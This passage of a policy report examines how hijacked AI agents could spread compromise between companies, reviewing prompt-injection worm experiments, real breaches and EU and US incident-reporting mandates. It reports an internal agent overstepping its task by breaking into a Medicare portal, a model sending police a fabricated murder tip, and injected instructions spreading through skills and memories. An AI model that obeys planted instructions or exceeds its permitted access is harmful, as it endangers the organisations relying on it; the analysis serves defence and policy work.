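The success rate also depends on the generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) claims that the company's latest models score so high on the common tests of resistance to attack that the tests no longer tell them apart, while its earlier models remain highly vulnerable to the automated attacker it trained. Four of the five models in the OpenClaw experiment were among the most popular on that platform in early 2026, so a company that has since upgraded may face a lower rate. But many companies are slow to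 upgrade, and the simulations eventually produced an attack that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants.

The largest unknown is *k*, the number of other companies' agents that a typical company's agent reaches, which nobody seems to have measured. The Australian firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected their agents deliberately, which suggests that *k* is often zero. Programmers who take skills from the same public collections may have far more connections. The reproduction number is zero if *k* is zero, whatever the success rate, but it is two if *k* is five, even for the most resistant model in the OpenClaw experiment, against which 40% of attacks succeeded.

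### Breaches outside the laboratory

In the best-known large breach involving an AI agent's access, attackers used stolen credentials and did not need to hijack the agent. Companies put Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software firm Salesloft, on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many connected it to their customer records at Salesforce, a provider of business databases. Salesloft held the access tokens, digital keys that let Drift open those records. In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens to export data from one client's account after another. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Victims included security companies such as Cloudflare and Zscaler.

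Salesloft Drift was mainly a case of common exposure. Hundreds of companies depended on one supplier's store of tokens, and no client infected another. It was partly contagion, because Salesloft's failure caused the others. The attackers also searched the exported records for more passwords and cloud keys, which could have let them into other systems. If they used a key from one client to break into another company, that step was contagion in the full sense.

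The reproduction number describes this breach badly. One company's failure led to some 700 others, and few or no further failures resulting from those 700 have been made public. The average number of new victims per victim is just under one, as in any finished outbreak that began with a single victim. That average does not reflect the most important fact, that one company held keys to all the others' systems. Authorities that waited for evidence of a self-copying worm would have ignored the largest breach of this kind so far.

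A smaller case in October 2026 followed the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that somebody planted a tampered version of the extension that adds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to code editors. The tampered version tried to give the attacker lasting access to each machine. Cursor, which makes one of those editors, said the tampered version was in its marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The article describes no way for one victim's machine to infect another's.

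Ordinary malware did spread from one software developer to another. In August 2026 attackers took over the account of a programmer who maintains popular packages on npm, a software registry. Their worm, ChainDrop, used stolen publishing credentials to alter every other package the victim could publish, then did the same to programmers who had installed an altered package. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reported more than 400 compromised packages. The attackers had also changed project settings so that the worm would start when a programmer opened an infected project in Claude Code. The worm searched victims' machines for credentials to AI services.

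ChainDrop thus used an AI agent as one way into a machine without having to deceive it with false instructions. The worm still shows that credentials can spread a compromise quickly between organisations that have no contract with each other, and some agents hold the same kind of credentials.

People have tried to hijack deployed agents. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security firm Forever Security says it found a file of malicious instructions for coding agents on a customer's machine and stopped the attack before it did much harm. This is the firm's own account, and there is no sign that the attack spread to a second agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with injected instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, within 72 hours. The count does not measure how many agents followed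 the instructions.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a worm spreading between agents at different companies. Matsuoka looked for a more specific chain of events, in which a hidden instruction spreads widely, lies dormant and then triggers destruction in many places, and found no public case up to 5 August 2026. The Hugging Face case comes closest to agents drawing other agents into an attack, but those agents all belonged to OpenAI, and no outsider had planted an instruction.

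Two events in November could be confused with a compromise spreading between agents. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Google discovered what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, in which Russian-speaking hackers used agents to find and exploit software flaws. The agents attacked French media, entertainment and education websites, not other agents. After outages at Microsoft, an American airline and the US aviation regulator, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to technical faults such as a router installation.

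The absence of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring. A false rule that spreads between companies may look like an unrelated error in each of them, so some cascades could have gone unrecognised. But a fast worm like the one in the OpenClaw experiment would be hard to miss, and criminals have had several months to copy the idea. The most likely explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that stolen credentials and poisoned packages still work well enough for criminals, and that few companies' agents are connected to each other.

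### Whether ordinary defences would have been enough

Ordinary security measures could have prevented most of the damage in the Salesloft Drift breach. A token that expires quickly or works only from approved internet addresses is of little use to a thief. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, also used Drift and reported that its restrictions on internet addresses blocked the attackers. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the stolen tokens on 20 August, which ended their use. Only a supplier could stop the attack everywhere at once, because no client could cancel the tokens of the 700 other clients.

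The record with ordinary worms is less encouraging. In May 2026 an earlier relative of ChainDrop put 639 malicious package versions on npm within an hour before defenders halted it. npm then began to scan every new version before release. Yet in September, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, four packages with exactly the same malicious file passed the scan. Security companies had known that file's digital fingerprint for months, which should have made it easy to detect. An instruction that agents reword would be harder to catch.

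Defences that do not rely on recognising the attack did much better in the experiments. The sandbox worked because the worm had to change the agent's permanent instructions, and the sandbox discarded those changes. Sandboxes and restrictions on outgoing traffic are familiar security measures that do not depend on the model's judgement, and existing rules could already require them. The written warning was the weakest defence in the OpenClaw experiment and the only one specific to AI.

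But the sandbox's perfect score would not carry over to every case. The freight company's agent has to write to the shared planning file, and the wholesaler's agent has to read it, for the file to be useful. A sandbox that allows this also lets the false rule through. The same is true of an assistant whose owner wants it to remember things from one day to the next.

In these cases a company needs a check on what the agent accepts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a test of one such check, a program that examines each new memory for instructions that came from somebody other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The test did not include an attacker who knew about the check and tried to evade it. The researchers also suggest screening the most widely shared files first, since a few of them caused much of the spread. The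 company that hosts such a file can see how many others read it, which the freight company and the wholesaler usually can't.

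## Which harms and which organisations the mandates leave out

An agent platform can protect thousands of customers by screening the skills it distributes. But it has a legal duty to screen them only if a mandate covers the platform, and authorities will act on customers' losses only if the mandate counts losses of that kind as harm. A hypothetical security failure that spreads to four kinds of victim illustrates both conditions.

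A software firm with 20 employees makes a skill that sends payment reminders. Customers install it from an agent platform, a company that hosts agents for businesses and private individuals and offers skills for those agents. A stranger sends the firm a bug report with hidden instructions. The firm's coding agent follows them, and the next version of the skill carries the instructions to every agent that uses it.

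One of those agents does the billing at a hospital. It tells patients that their appointments are cancelled, and the outpatient clinic is almost empty for two days. It also sends instructions to an agent at the hospital's bank, which follows them and pays €300,000 in false invoices. 100,000 people also use the same skill in their personal assistants, and each assistant spends €50 on a subscription that its owner never ordered. The hospital and the 100,000 people have a common exposure to the skill, whereas the bank's loss is contagion from the hospital.

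The table assumes that the events happen in the EU for the ESRB and NIS2, and in the United States for CISA.

| | ESRB | NIS2 | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm, 20 staff | No. It is outside the financial system. | Normally no. Software publishers are not a listed type, and the firm is too small. It may report voluntarily. | Partly. It belongs to the information technology sector and can ask for help, but is probably too small for the coming reporting rule. |
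| Hospital | No, unless its failure threatens the financial system. | Yes, as a healthcare provider in Annex I. It must secure its systems and report, and an authority can give it orders. | Yes, as part of the healthcare sector. It can get help and will probably have to report, but CISA cannot give it orders. |
| Bank | Indirectly. The ESRB can warn its supervisors if the whole system is at risk. | Listed in Annex I, but DORA's duties replace those of NIS2. | Yes, as part of the financial sector. CISA can help, but only its own regulators can give it orders. |
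| 100,000 people | No. Their losses are too small to affect the financial system. | Not as entities with duties. Damage to them can make a covered company's incident significant. | No. They are not critical infrastructure, though CISA can publish warnings. |
| Agent platform | No, though the ESRB can raise the issue with authorities if banks depend on it. | Probably, as a cloud or managed service provider in Annex I, if it has at least 50 staff. It must then secure its service and report. | Probably, as part of the information technology sector. It can get help and, if large enough, will have to report. |

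Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *What Is the Impact of the EU's New Network and Information Systems* (2024) confirms the DORA exception for the bank. NIS2 also excludes any institution that a member state has exempted from DORA, so a few institutions fall outside both laws.

The software firm matters most to the cascade and has the fewest duties. Member states must offer guidance and assistance to small companies outside NIS2, but the firm can ignore it. The firm may have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. Its customers and partners can also put pressure on it. The hospital has to consider the security of its direct suppliers, and the European Commission expects cloud and managed service providers to include security clauses in their supplier contracts. The platform could use such a clause to make the firm check each new version of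 a skill, but only if the firm counts as its supplier rather than its customer.

### Where AI companies fall in the NIS2 annexes

The EU's NIS2 directive does not list AI as a category in either of its annexes, so it covers an AI company only if the company fits another category.

Agent platforms have the best chance of fitting a category the mandates cover, because they may count as cloud computing services. A cloud computing service must give customers remote access to shared computing resources and let them administer those resources on demand, according to *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, a guide from BvD, a German association of data protection officers. This means customers can assign themselves capacity, such as server time, without dealing with the provider. The resources can include software, according to *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*. A platform where a customer opens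 an account and starts ten agents without speaking to anybody should therefore qualify. Prighter's *Recital 34* (2025) records that lawmakers also expected new kinds of cloud service to appear, which favours a flexible reading.

Platforms that set up and manage each customer's agents are less obviously cloud providers, but they probably count as managed service providers. Annex I lists managed service providers under business-to-business services, so a platform that manages agents only for private individuals would probably not qualify.

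Annex II could also cover a platform that lets consumers buy skills from other companies, as an online marketplace. It might cover a site like Moltbook, where agents post messages to one another, as a social networking platform if the people who own the agents count as its users.

The stronger argument is that a model provider selling access over the internet belongs in the cloud category. Its customers share a pool of processors and buy as much capacity as they need without the provider's help, much like customers of other online software. There is a reasonable case against coverage, because these customers send text and get text back, and do not administer anything. If the category does cover model providers, an American provider would have to appoint a representative in the EU. If it failed to, any member state where it offered its service could take legal action.

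A developer that only publishes a model for others to download does not offer a service, so the cloud category does not apply. It might count as a research organisation, which Annex II covers if its main goal is applied research for commercial use. A young laboratory with no product could fit that description more easily than a company that earns most of its money from subscriptions.

An open-source agent project is the least likely to be covered. An entity under NIS2 must be a person or organisation that national law recognises, and a loose group of volunteers may be neither. A foundation that manages the project would be an entity, but publishing software is not one of the activities NIS2 covers. *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 81 to 90* lists "software editors", meaning publishers, among the suppliers whose risks other companies should address. A consultant who installs the project's agents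 for clinics would be a managed service provider, but usually too small for NIS2 to cover.

NIS2's size rule applies to every category that might fit an AI company. A start-up with 15 employees and modest revenue could host all 100,000 personal assistants and stay outside the directive unless a member state designated it.

Larger platforms may face lighter supervision under the proposed small mid-cap class. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* gives the financial limits for this class as €150 million in revenue or €129 million on the balance sheet. Under the proposal, a cloud platform with 400 staff and €100 million in revenue would change from an essential entity to an important one, regardless of how many agents it hosted.

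Even a covered company only has to protect its own systems and services. A model provider may have to report a break-in at its data centre, but it may not have to report that a customer's agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a bug report, because the provider's own service is working normally. Developers of the most capable models have broader duties under the AI Act, but those duties leave out most platforms and nearly all open-source projects.

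### A loss of €50 each

The 100,000 people lose €5 million in total, and no essential service stops. None of these people is required to report anything, so a mandatory report under NIS2 would most likely have to come from the platform.

Under Article 23, harm to customers is enough to make an incident significant only if the damage is "considerable". A €50 loss would not be considerable for one person. An authority could reasonably add the losses together, since the article refers to other persons in the plural, but it does not specify whether the damage must be considerable for each of them.

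For cloud providers, managed service providers and online marketplaces, the criteria in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 cover death and considerable damage to health, but not money that customers lose. They cover the company's own direct financial loss if it exceeds €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The European Commission describes the criteria as exhaustive, though member states may still adopt stricter rules.

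A company that compensates its customers takes on their losses. A platform with turnover above €10 million would cross the €500,000 threshold if it refunded more than 10,000 of the 100,000 people, but it might have almost no loss of its own if it refunded nobody. Incidents that could cause such a loss also count, so a platform that expects to owe refunds should report before it pays them. But a platform could argue that it owes nothing because its customers' own assistants authorised the payments. A company that gives refunds may therefore have to report an incident that another company could leave unreported by refusing them.

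An incident can also be significant if it compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data related to the service. If no attack is suspected, such an incident is significant when it affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. The following cases assume that a faulty update, with no attacker, makes the assistants buy the subscription, and that each platform's turnover exceeds €10 million.

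| | Victims per platform | Users who must be affected | Platform's refunds | Duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, 1.5 million users, no refunds | 100,000 | More than 75,000 | None | Yes, if the fault compromised its data |
| One platform, 3 million users, full refunds | 100,000 | More than 150,000 | €5 million | Yes, because of its own loss |
| One platform, 3 million users, no refunds | 100,000 | More than 150,000 | None | Probably not |
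| Fifty platforms, 200,000 users each, full refunds | 2,000 | More than 10,000 | €100,000 each | No |

The same people lose a total of €5 million in every row. In the last row they all get their money back, yet no platform has to tell the authorities what happened. The regulation does combine small incidents that share a cause and happen at least twice within six months. But like the financial standard, it combines them only within one company, and only to measure that company's own loss.

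The result changes if an attack is suspected, because the regulation then sets no minimum number of users. If the platform found the hidden instruction in the reminder skill and suspected malice, even a few victims might be enough. The platform could reply that it delivered exactly the file the software firm had uploaded, so none of its own data was compromised. The same doubt arose when PyPI distributed the harmful package that Anthropic's model had published.

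The ESRB and CISA would have less reason to act than the NIS2 authorities. A loss of €5 million would not endanger the financial system or cause any of CISA's National Critical Functions to fail. Even a much larger loss might not give them reason to act. If ten million people lost €50 each, the total would be €500 million, but hospitals, power companies and payment systems could all still be working.

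When the European Union adopted NIS2, it said it was extending the law to cover services "of vital importance to key societal and economic activities". Households benefit when companies protect those services, and the directive requires companies to try to limit the effect of incidents on their customers. It does not otherwise protect household savings.

### The case for a narrow mandate

A defender of the existing mandates could argue that these omissions are not a flaw, because other authorities already deal with theft from consumers, leaks of personal data and computer crime. NIS2 leaves data protection and cybercrime law untouched and requires its authorities to cooperate with data protection authorities and the police. If a company's security failings could lead to a leak of personal data, the cyber authority must inform the data protection authority. The cyber authority can't fine a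 company that the data protection authority has already fined for the same conduct. The EU evidently meant several bodies to share the work.

A narrow mandate also helps an authority decide what to do first. The specialists who would investigate 100,000 unwanted subscriptions are also needed to help the hospital restore its appointments. Auburn objects to the overstretched term "critical infrastructure" in the United States for the same reason. Reporting is also expensive for small companies, and the European Commission wants to cut administrative costs by 25% overall and by 35% for small and medium-sized enterprises.

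The argument holds for most losses that money can fully repair, because they can be remedied without an authority that can disconnect hospitals. Data protection law applies to companies of any size, so it would cover the software firm if it leaked customer records. Banks and platforms can refund payments, and consumer organisations in the EU can sue on behalf of many people.

These laws also have gaps. Data protection law requires personal data, criminal law usually requires intent, and consumer law requires a trader to hold responsible. If a mistake in a volunteer's free skill made 100,000 assistants waste €50 each, there might be no personal data, intent or trader involved. That would be unfair to the victims, but it is a weak reason for a systemic mandate because legislators could close the gap more cheaply by making platforms refund such payments.

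### Small compromises that add up

The argument for a narrow mandate is much weaker if the attacker still controls the assistants after the theft. A loss of €50 measures what the attacker has taken so far and is a poor guide to what 100,000 assistants could do together.

When the assistants first began to obey the attacker, the only visible harm was an unwanted subscription. Suppose that a month later the attacker tells each assistant to book an appointment for its owner at one of the hospitals in a region. If those hospitals together offer 20,000 appointments a week, the assistants fill five weeks of them. The requests come from real people's accounts, so the hospitals can't easily separate them from genuine ones. The hospitals must report this severe disruption, but the authority that supervises them has no power over the assistants' owners, or over the platform if it is too small for NIS2.

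Ordinary computers have been used in much the same way. In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, malware that had taken over household devices such as cameras and video recorders, to flood the company Dyn with traffic. Dyn ran part of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, and many popular websites became hard to reach for hours. Most of the devices' owners had lost nothing they would have noticed, so a rule based on their losses would have given no warning.

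Nobody has publicly documented an attack of this kind through hijacked AI agents. Infections persisted in the OpenClaw and file-sharing experiments, so assistants could plausibly keep an attacker's instructions for weeks. It is less certain that an attacker could direct 100,000 of them at one target.

EU law treats a dormant compromise of a cloud provider's systems as serious enough that the provider must report it, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The European Commission gives the example of an attacker who gains access to a company's systems in order to disrupt its services later. But the rule concerns unauthorised access to the provider's own systems, which the hijacking of a hosted assistant may not involve. It clearly does not cover assistants on people's own phones.

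NIS2 covers all DNS service providers, however small, because so many others depend on them. The Commission wants to apply the normal size rule to them, which would exclude the smallest. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, supports the lighter class for small mid-caps but wants DNS service providers to stay in scope. As with a small DNS provider, the number of people a small agent platform employs is a poor guide to the damage that could pass through it.

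Defenders of a narrow mandate can answer this objection by proposing that authorities still protect only essential services, but judge a compromise by the harm it could do to those services rather than the harm it has done so far. NIS2 already allows some of this. National incident response teams monitor threats across the country, and anyone may voluntarily report a significant threat to them. NIS2 defines such a threat by its potential to cause severe harm, so 100,000 hijacked assistants would qualify if they could disrupt a hospital.

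Regulators can't rely much on voluntary reports, since a platform gains little by admitting that strangers control its customers' assistants. The Commission could add a criterion to the Implementing Regulation requiring platforms to report whenever they find more than a set number of agents following the same outsider's instructions, whatever the financial loss. Legislators would have to waive the size rule for platforms that host very many agents. These changes would still miss assistants that people run on their own devices, because there may be no company able to count them.

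## Whether authorities would know in time and could stop a cascade

A platform that must report hijacked agents can report only the ones it finds. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not hear of it until September. The agent compromised no other agents, so this was not a cascade. But the government has since tabled in parliament emails and text messages that date almost every step from the break-in to when senior officials learned of it.

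### How Australia learned of the Medicare break-in

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health statistics institute. It then turned to the agency Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to OpenAI's later email, the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

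| Step | Australian date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team records the incident | by 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days |
| Services Australia's security team reads the email | 11 September | almost 36 hours |
| The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |
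| The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | about 19 September | 4 days |

It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent entered the portal, so some accounts count 84 days until the email instead of 83. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, a difference that time zones may also explain.

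If a law had required a report within 24 hours, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 13 August, four weeks sooner than it did but still 55 days after the break-in. Nobody knew about the break-in for the first 54 days, and reporting deadlines of this kind start when a company becomes aware of an incident. NIS2's early warning and the proposed CIRCIA rule both work roughly that way. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that California's 24-hour limit for AI incidents that threaten lives runs from discovery.

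Anthropic took even longer to notice a less serious event. On 18 July, one of its models was running automated tests on randomly selected websites when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. The tip had gone straight to a spam folder.

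At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He said OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). This is a bad sign for cascades, because the agent exploited a server weakness, which is something security teams look for, and they still missed it. A hijacked agent that uses valid permissions would give them less to find.

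Better monitoring seems to help. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. He credited the monitoring with letting OpenAI tell the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

OpenAI could also look for past incidents because it keeps records of its training runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, and it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. A freight company has neither the records nor the budget for such a search, though it also has much less to search. A hospital that runs out of a drug will ask why within days, but a leak of customer records could stay hidden for much longer.

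A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives it a reason not to look for incidents, much as Reed and colleagues warned about monitoring. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, experimenting with legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and developing more reliable ways to identify whose agent did what. Rules like these could speed up discovery, which a reporting deadline can't do.

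### What a delay costs in a cascade

A month's delay in the Medicare case did little damage because the agent had finished. In a cascade, the damage grows while people wait. If each compromised agent compromises *R* others in its one round of contacts, the total after *n* rounds, including the first agent, is

(Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (R − 1)

An OpenClaw agent with two peers has a reproduction number of 1.26. At that rate, the total number of infected agents reaches about 21 after 7 rounds, 119 after 14 and 3,100 after 28, as long as plenty of healthy agents remain.

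If agents read a shared file once a day, 28 rounds take four weeks, and a 24-hour reporting rule would be very useful if somebody noticed the false instruction early. If agents exchange messages every minute, 28 rounds take less than half an hour. A report due the next day would then come too late to limit the first outbreak, though it could help victims repair their systems and warn companies that the attack had not yet reached.

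### Who stopped the npm worm

In September 2025, a worm that its makers called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. It is a useful test case because defenders contained it. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials and published what it found in a public repository. If it found a key that allowed publishing on npm, it added itself to other packages the programmer maintained, which could then infect anyone who installed them.

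The first infected packages appeared on 14 September. The next day a programmer, Daniel Pereira, warned publicly that a widely used component contained malicious code, and several security firms quickly published analyses. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained recognisable traces of the worm. CISA published an alert on 23 September, advising organisations to check which packages their software used, go back to versions from before 16 September and replace credentials that the worm might have stolen.

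Little is publicly known about the European response. Some national cyber agencies warned companies, but neither ENISA nor EU-CyCLONe appears to have announced a joint response. Both do much of their work in private.

Programmers and security firms found the worm, and GitHub stopped it from spreading. GitHub could do this because every copy had to pass through npm, a registry it controlled, and its own terms let it remove malicious packages without an order. CISA's alert came nine days after the first infection and helped with the cleanup. The alert was still useful because removing a package from npm does not delete it from computers that have installed it or disable stolen keys.

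A new version of the worm infected hundreds more packages in late November, before GitHub had finished withdrawing the older publishing keys, which never expired. The worms that attacked npm in 2026 also relied on stolen publishing credentials. GitHub could end an outbreak within days, but making the next one less likely meant changing how thousands of programmers publish software. A regulator might have set an earlier deadline for that change, though GitHub had reason to fear that a rushed change would break its users' software.

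An attack through a poisoned skill in one registry would look much like this. The freight example has no equivalent of npm, because the false rule passes through a document, a planning file and messages to hospitals, and no single company runs all three.

### Who holds the switches

Four kinds of action could stop a cascade among agents, and private companies control nearly all the means of carrying them out. The table covers only NIS2 and CISA because the ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot order any of these actions.

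| Action | Who can take it | Can a NIS2 authority order it? | Can CISA order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | The company that issued them, such as a login service or the supplier of a connected tool | Yes, if that company is an essential entity and the order is needed to prevent or remedy an incident | Only for credentials that civilian federal agencies control |
| Withdraw a shared skill or file | The registry, agent platform or file host | On the same condition, which small and volunteer-run registries will usually not meet | No, but it can make civilian federal agencies remove their copies |
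| Suspend a model interface | The model's developer, or a cloud company that resells access | Possibly, if the developer counts as an essential cloud provider. Otherwise it can only tell essential customers to stop using the model | No, but it can make civilian federal agencies stop using the model |
| Isolate agents | Each agent's owner, or the platform that hosts the agents | Yes for an essential entity such as a large hospital, but not for a private person or the freight company | Only for agents on civilian federal systems |

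Authorities would find it harder to give any of these orders to an important entity.

Each way of stopping a cascade has limits. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the Drift thefts by cancelling every token, but that does nothing about an agent that follows a false rule using access its owner wants it to have. Withdrawing a skill protects new customers, but agents that have already loaded it may keep its instructions in memory. Suspending a model interface stops every agent that depends on it, including healthy ones, but not agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. Isolating each compromised agent does the least damage elsewhere, but somebody has to identify those agents and reach all their owners.

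Two other EU laws go somewhat further than NIS2 on model interfaces. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. Under DORA, financial supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of a critical technology supplier. The procedures for using either power would normally take longer than a fast cascade. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reported it to the Commission's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which was reported in October.

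Orders from an authority would therefore matter mainly when whoever can stop the cascade refuses to act, cannot be found or fears being sued by its customers. None of these was the case with npm. A company that wants to help may still hesitate because, as Reid and colleagues noted, its legal protection is unclear. An order could give it legal cover, as could a law that protects companies acting in good faith.

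### Cutting off the wrong thing

An authority that acts quickly will sometimes be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a cascade is really under way, *L* the harm that cutting a connection would then prevent, and *C* the cost of cutting it. The cut is worthwhile if

p × L > C

Suppose a hospital would spend an extra €20,000 to order medicines by telephone for a day, and disconnecting its ordering agent would prevent €400,000 of harm if the agent were compromised. The hospital should disconnect the agent as soon as the probability of compromise exceeds 5%. Now suppose 10,000 companies use one model interface and a day without it costs each of them €1,000. Suspending it for a day costs €10 million. If the chance of a cascade is 50%, this is worthwhile only if the suspension would prevent more than €20 million of harm in a cascade.

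The numbers are invented, but the difference between the cases would be similar with real ones. Weak evidence can justify a narrow, easily reversed cut, but a cut that affects thousands of healthy agents needs strong evidence, which is scarce in the first hours. While authorities wait for that evidence, the cascade spreads and *L*, the loss a cut can still prevent, shrinks. A company that can block one skill or one customer's key has a better option than an authority that can only tell people to stop using a model.

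The formula also leaves out attackers who learn to exploit the response. If a few false reports were enough to make an authority disconnect a hospital's ordering agent, an attacker could cut off the hospital without touching its computers. Authorities would have to check reports, which takes time. Services Australia spent four days confirming a genuine one.

Some governments have become readier to accept brief outages. In October 2026 several of them temporarily closed their own websites because of a newly found flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este aici. Nu putem da timpul înapoi*. In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian Signals Directorate asks boards to tolerate more short interruptions to internet-facing services, including those caused by bad patches. The governments that closed their websites knew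 what depended on them, but an authority that disconnects somebody else's agent usually would not know what depends on it.

Organizations need that knowledge before the incident. At a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised companies to list the accounts, keys and delegated permissions that their AI systems hold. He also advised them to work out beforehand what they could isolate without breaking their operations, and what doing nothing would cost. A hospital that had done this could put its own figures into the formula in minutes.

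### Better reporting or a body with powers

The Medicare case supports better reporting and practice more than new powers to intervene. The government owned the portal and could repair it without anyone's permission, but it did not know about the break-in, and it lost another nine days after OpenAI reported it. OpenAI had written to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Kwon said that OpenAI's staff saw the break-in as a technical matter and so wrote to technical staff. An agreed contact and a rehearsal would have removed most of that delay.

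US policy leans the same way. The slides for *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) cite the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for building responses to AI incidents into existing incident response doctrine. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that cover advanced agents in training and evaluation. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. They also cover near misses, and developers can share both with the three agencies.

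A cascade of hijacked agents would mostly fall outside that definition. The practices treat an action directed by a prompt injection as instructed, so it cannot be the primary cause of a control incident. That distinction makes sense for studying why models misbehave, but it leaves the wholesaler's agent to ordinary cyber reporting, where a company can argue that nobody broke in. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga objects that the document is written for developers and offers victims little, and that the monitoring it recommends leaves out the access keys and accounts through which deployed agents act. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this view, but the Drift breach supports it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent incident reporting that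 also covers agents and openly available models. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on an openly available model, so no developer would have been able to report it.

There is little sign that authorities have rehearsed for a cascade between AI agents. In 2024, before companies used agents widely, CISA held tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes how the second one tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. There appears to be no published account of a 2026 exercise in which agents at different companies compromised one another. An exercise based on the freight case would show how long the hospitals take to trace the false rule back to the planning file, and whether the file's host answers a call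 from an authority it has never dealt with.

The case for a body with its own powers rests on companies having known about incidents and stayed silent. OpenAI did so for 29 days. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when a newspaper asked. Voluntary reporting relies on the company with the most to lose from disclosure. It also provides no way to check whether a company is looking for incidents at all, which a regulator with the right to inspect logs could do.

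Australia has drawn this conclusion from its own case. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September, and said it would set up a regulator for frontier AI companies. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents to the government quickly, or face significant penalties (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). The review had recommended only that the government consider mandatory reporting.

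Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government has not released the full review, and that the prime minister cited national security as the reason. It also reports that the federal police have not opened a criminal investigation, and that the review suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The government expects to put legislation to parliament in 2027.

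These powers would let the regulator obtain information and punish neglect, but nothing announced so far would let it withdraw a skill or disconnect an agent. That fits the evidence from Australia and npm, where whoever controlled the affected system acted once they knew, so an order to act would have added little. The argument for emergency powers would be stronger if a registry or file host had refused to act during an outbreak, but no such refusal seems to be on record. The Australian plan has a different gap. It covers frontier AI companies, so a small agent platform or volunteer-run registry could spread a malicious skill without having to tell the regulator.
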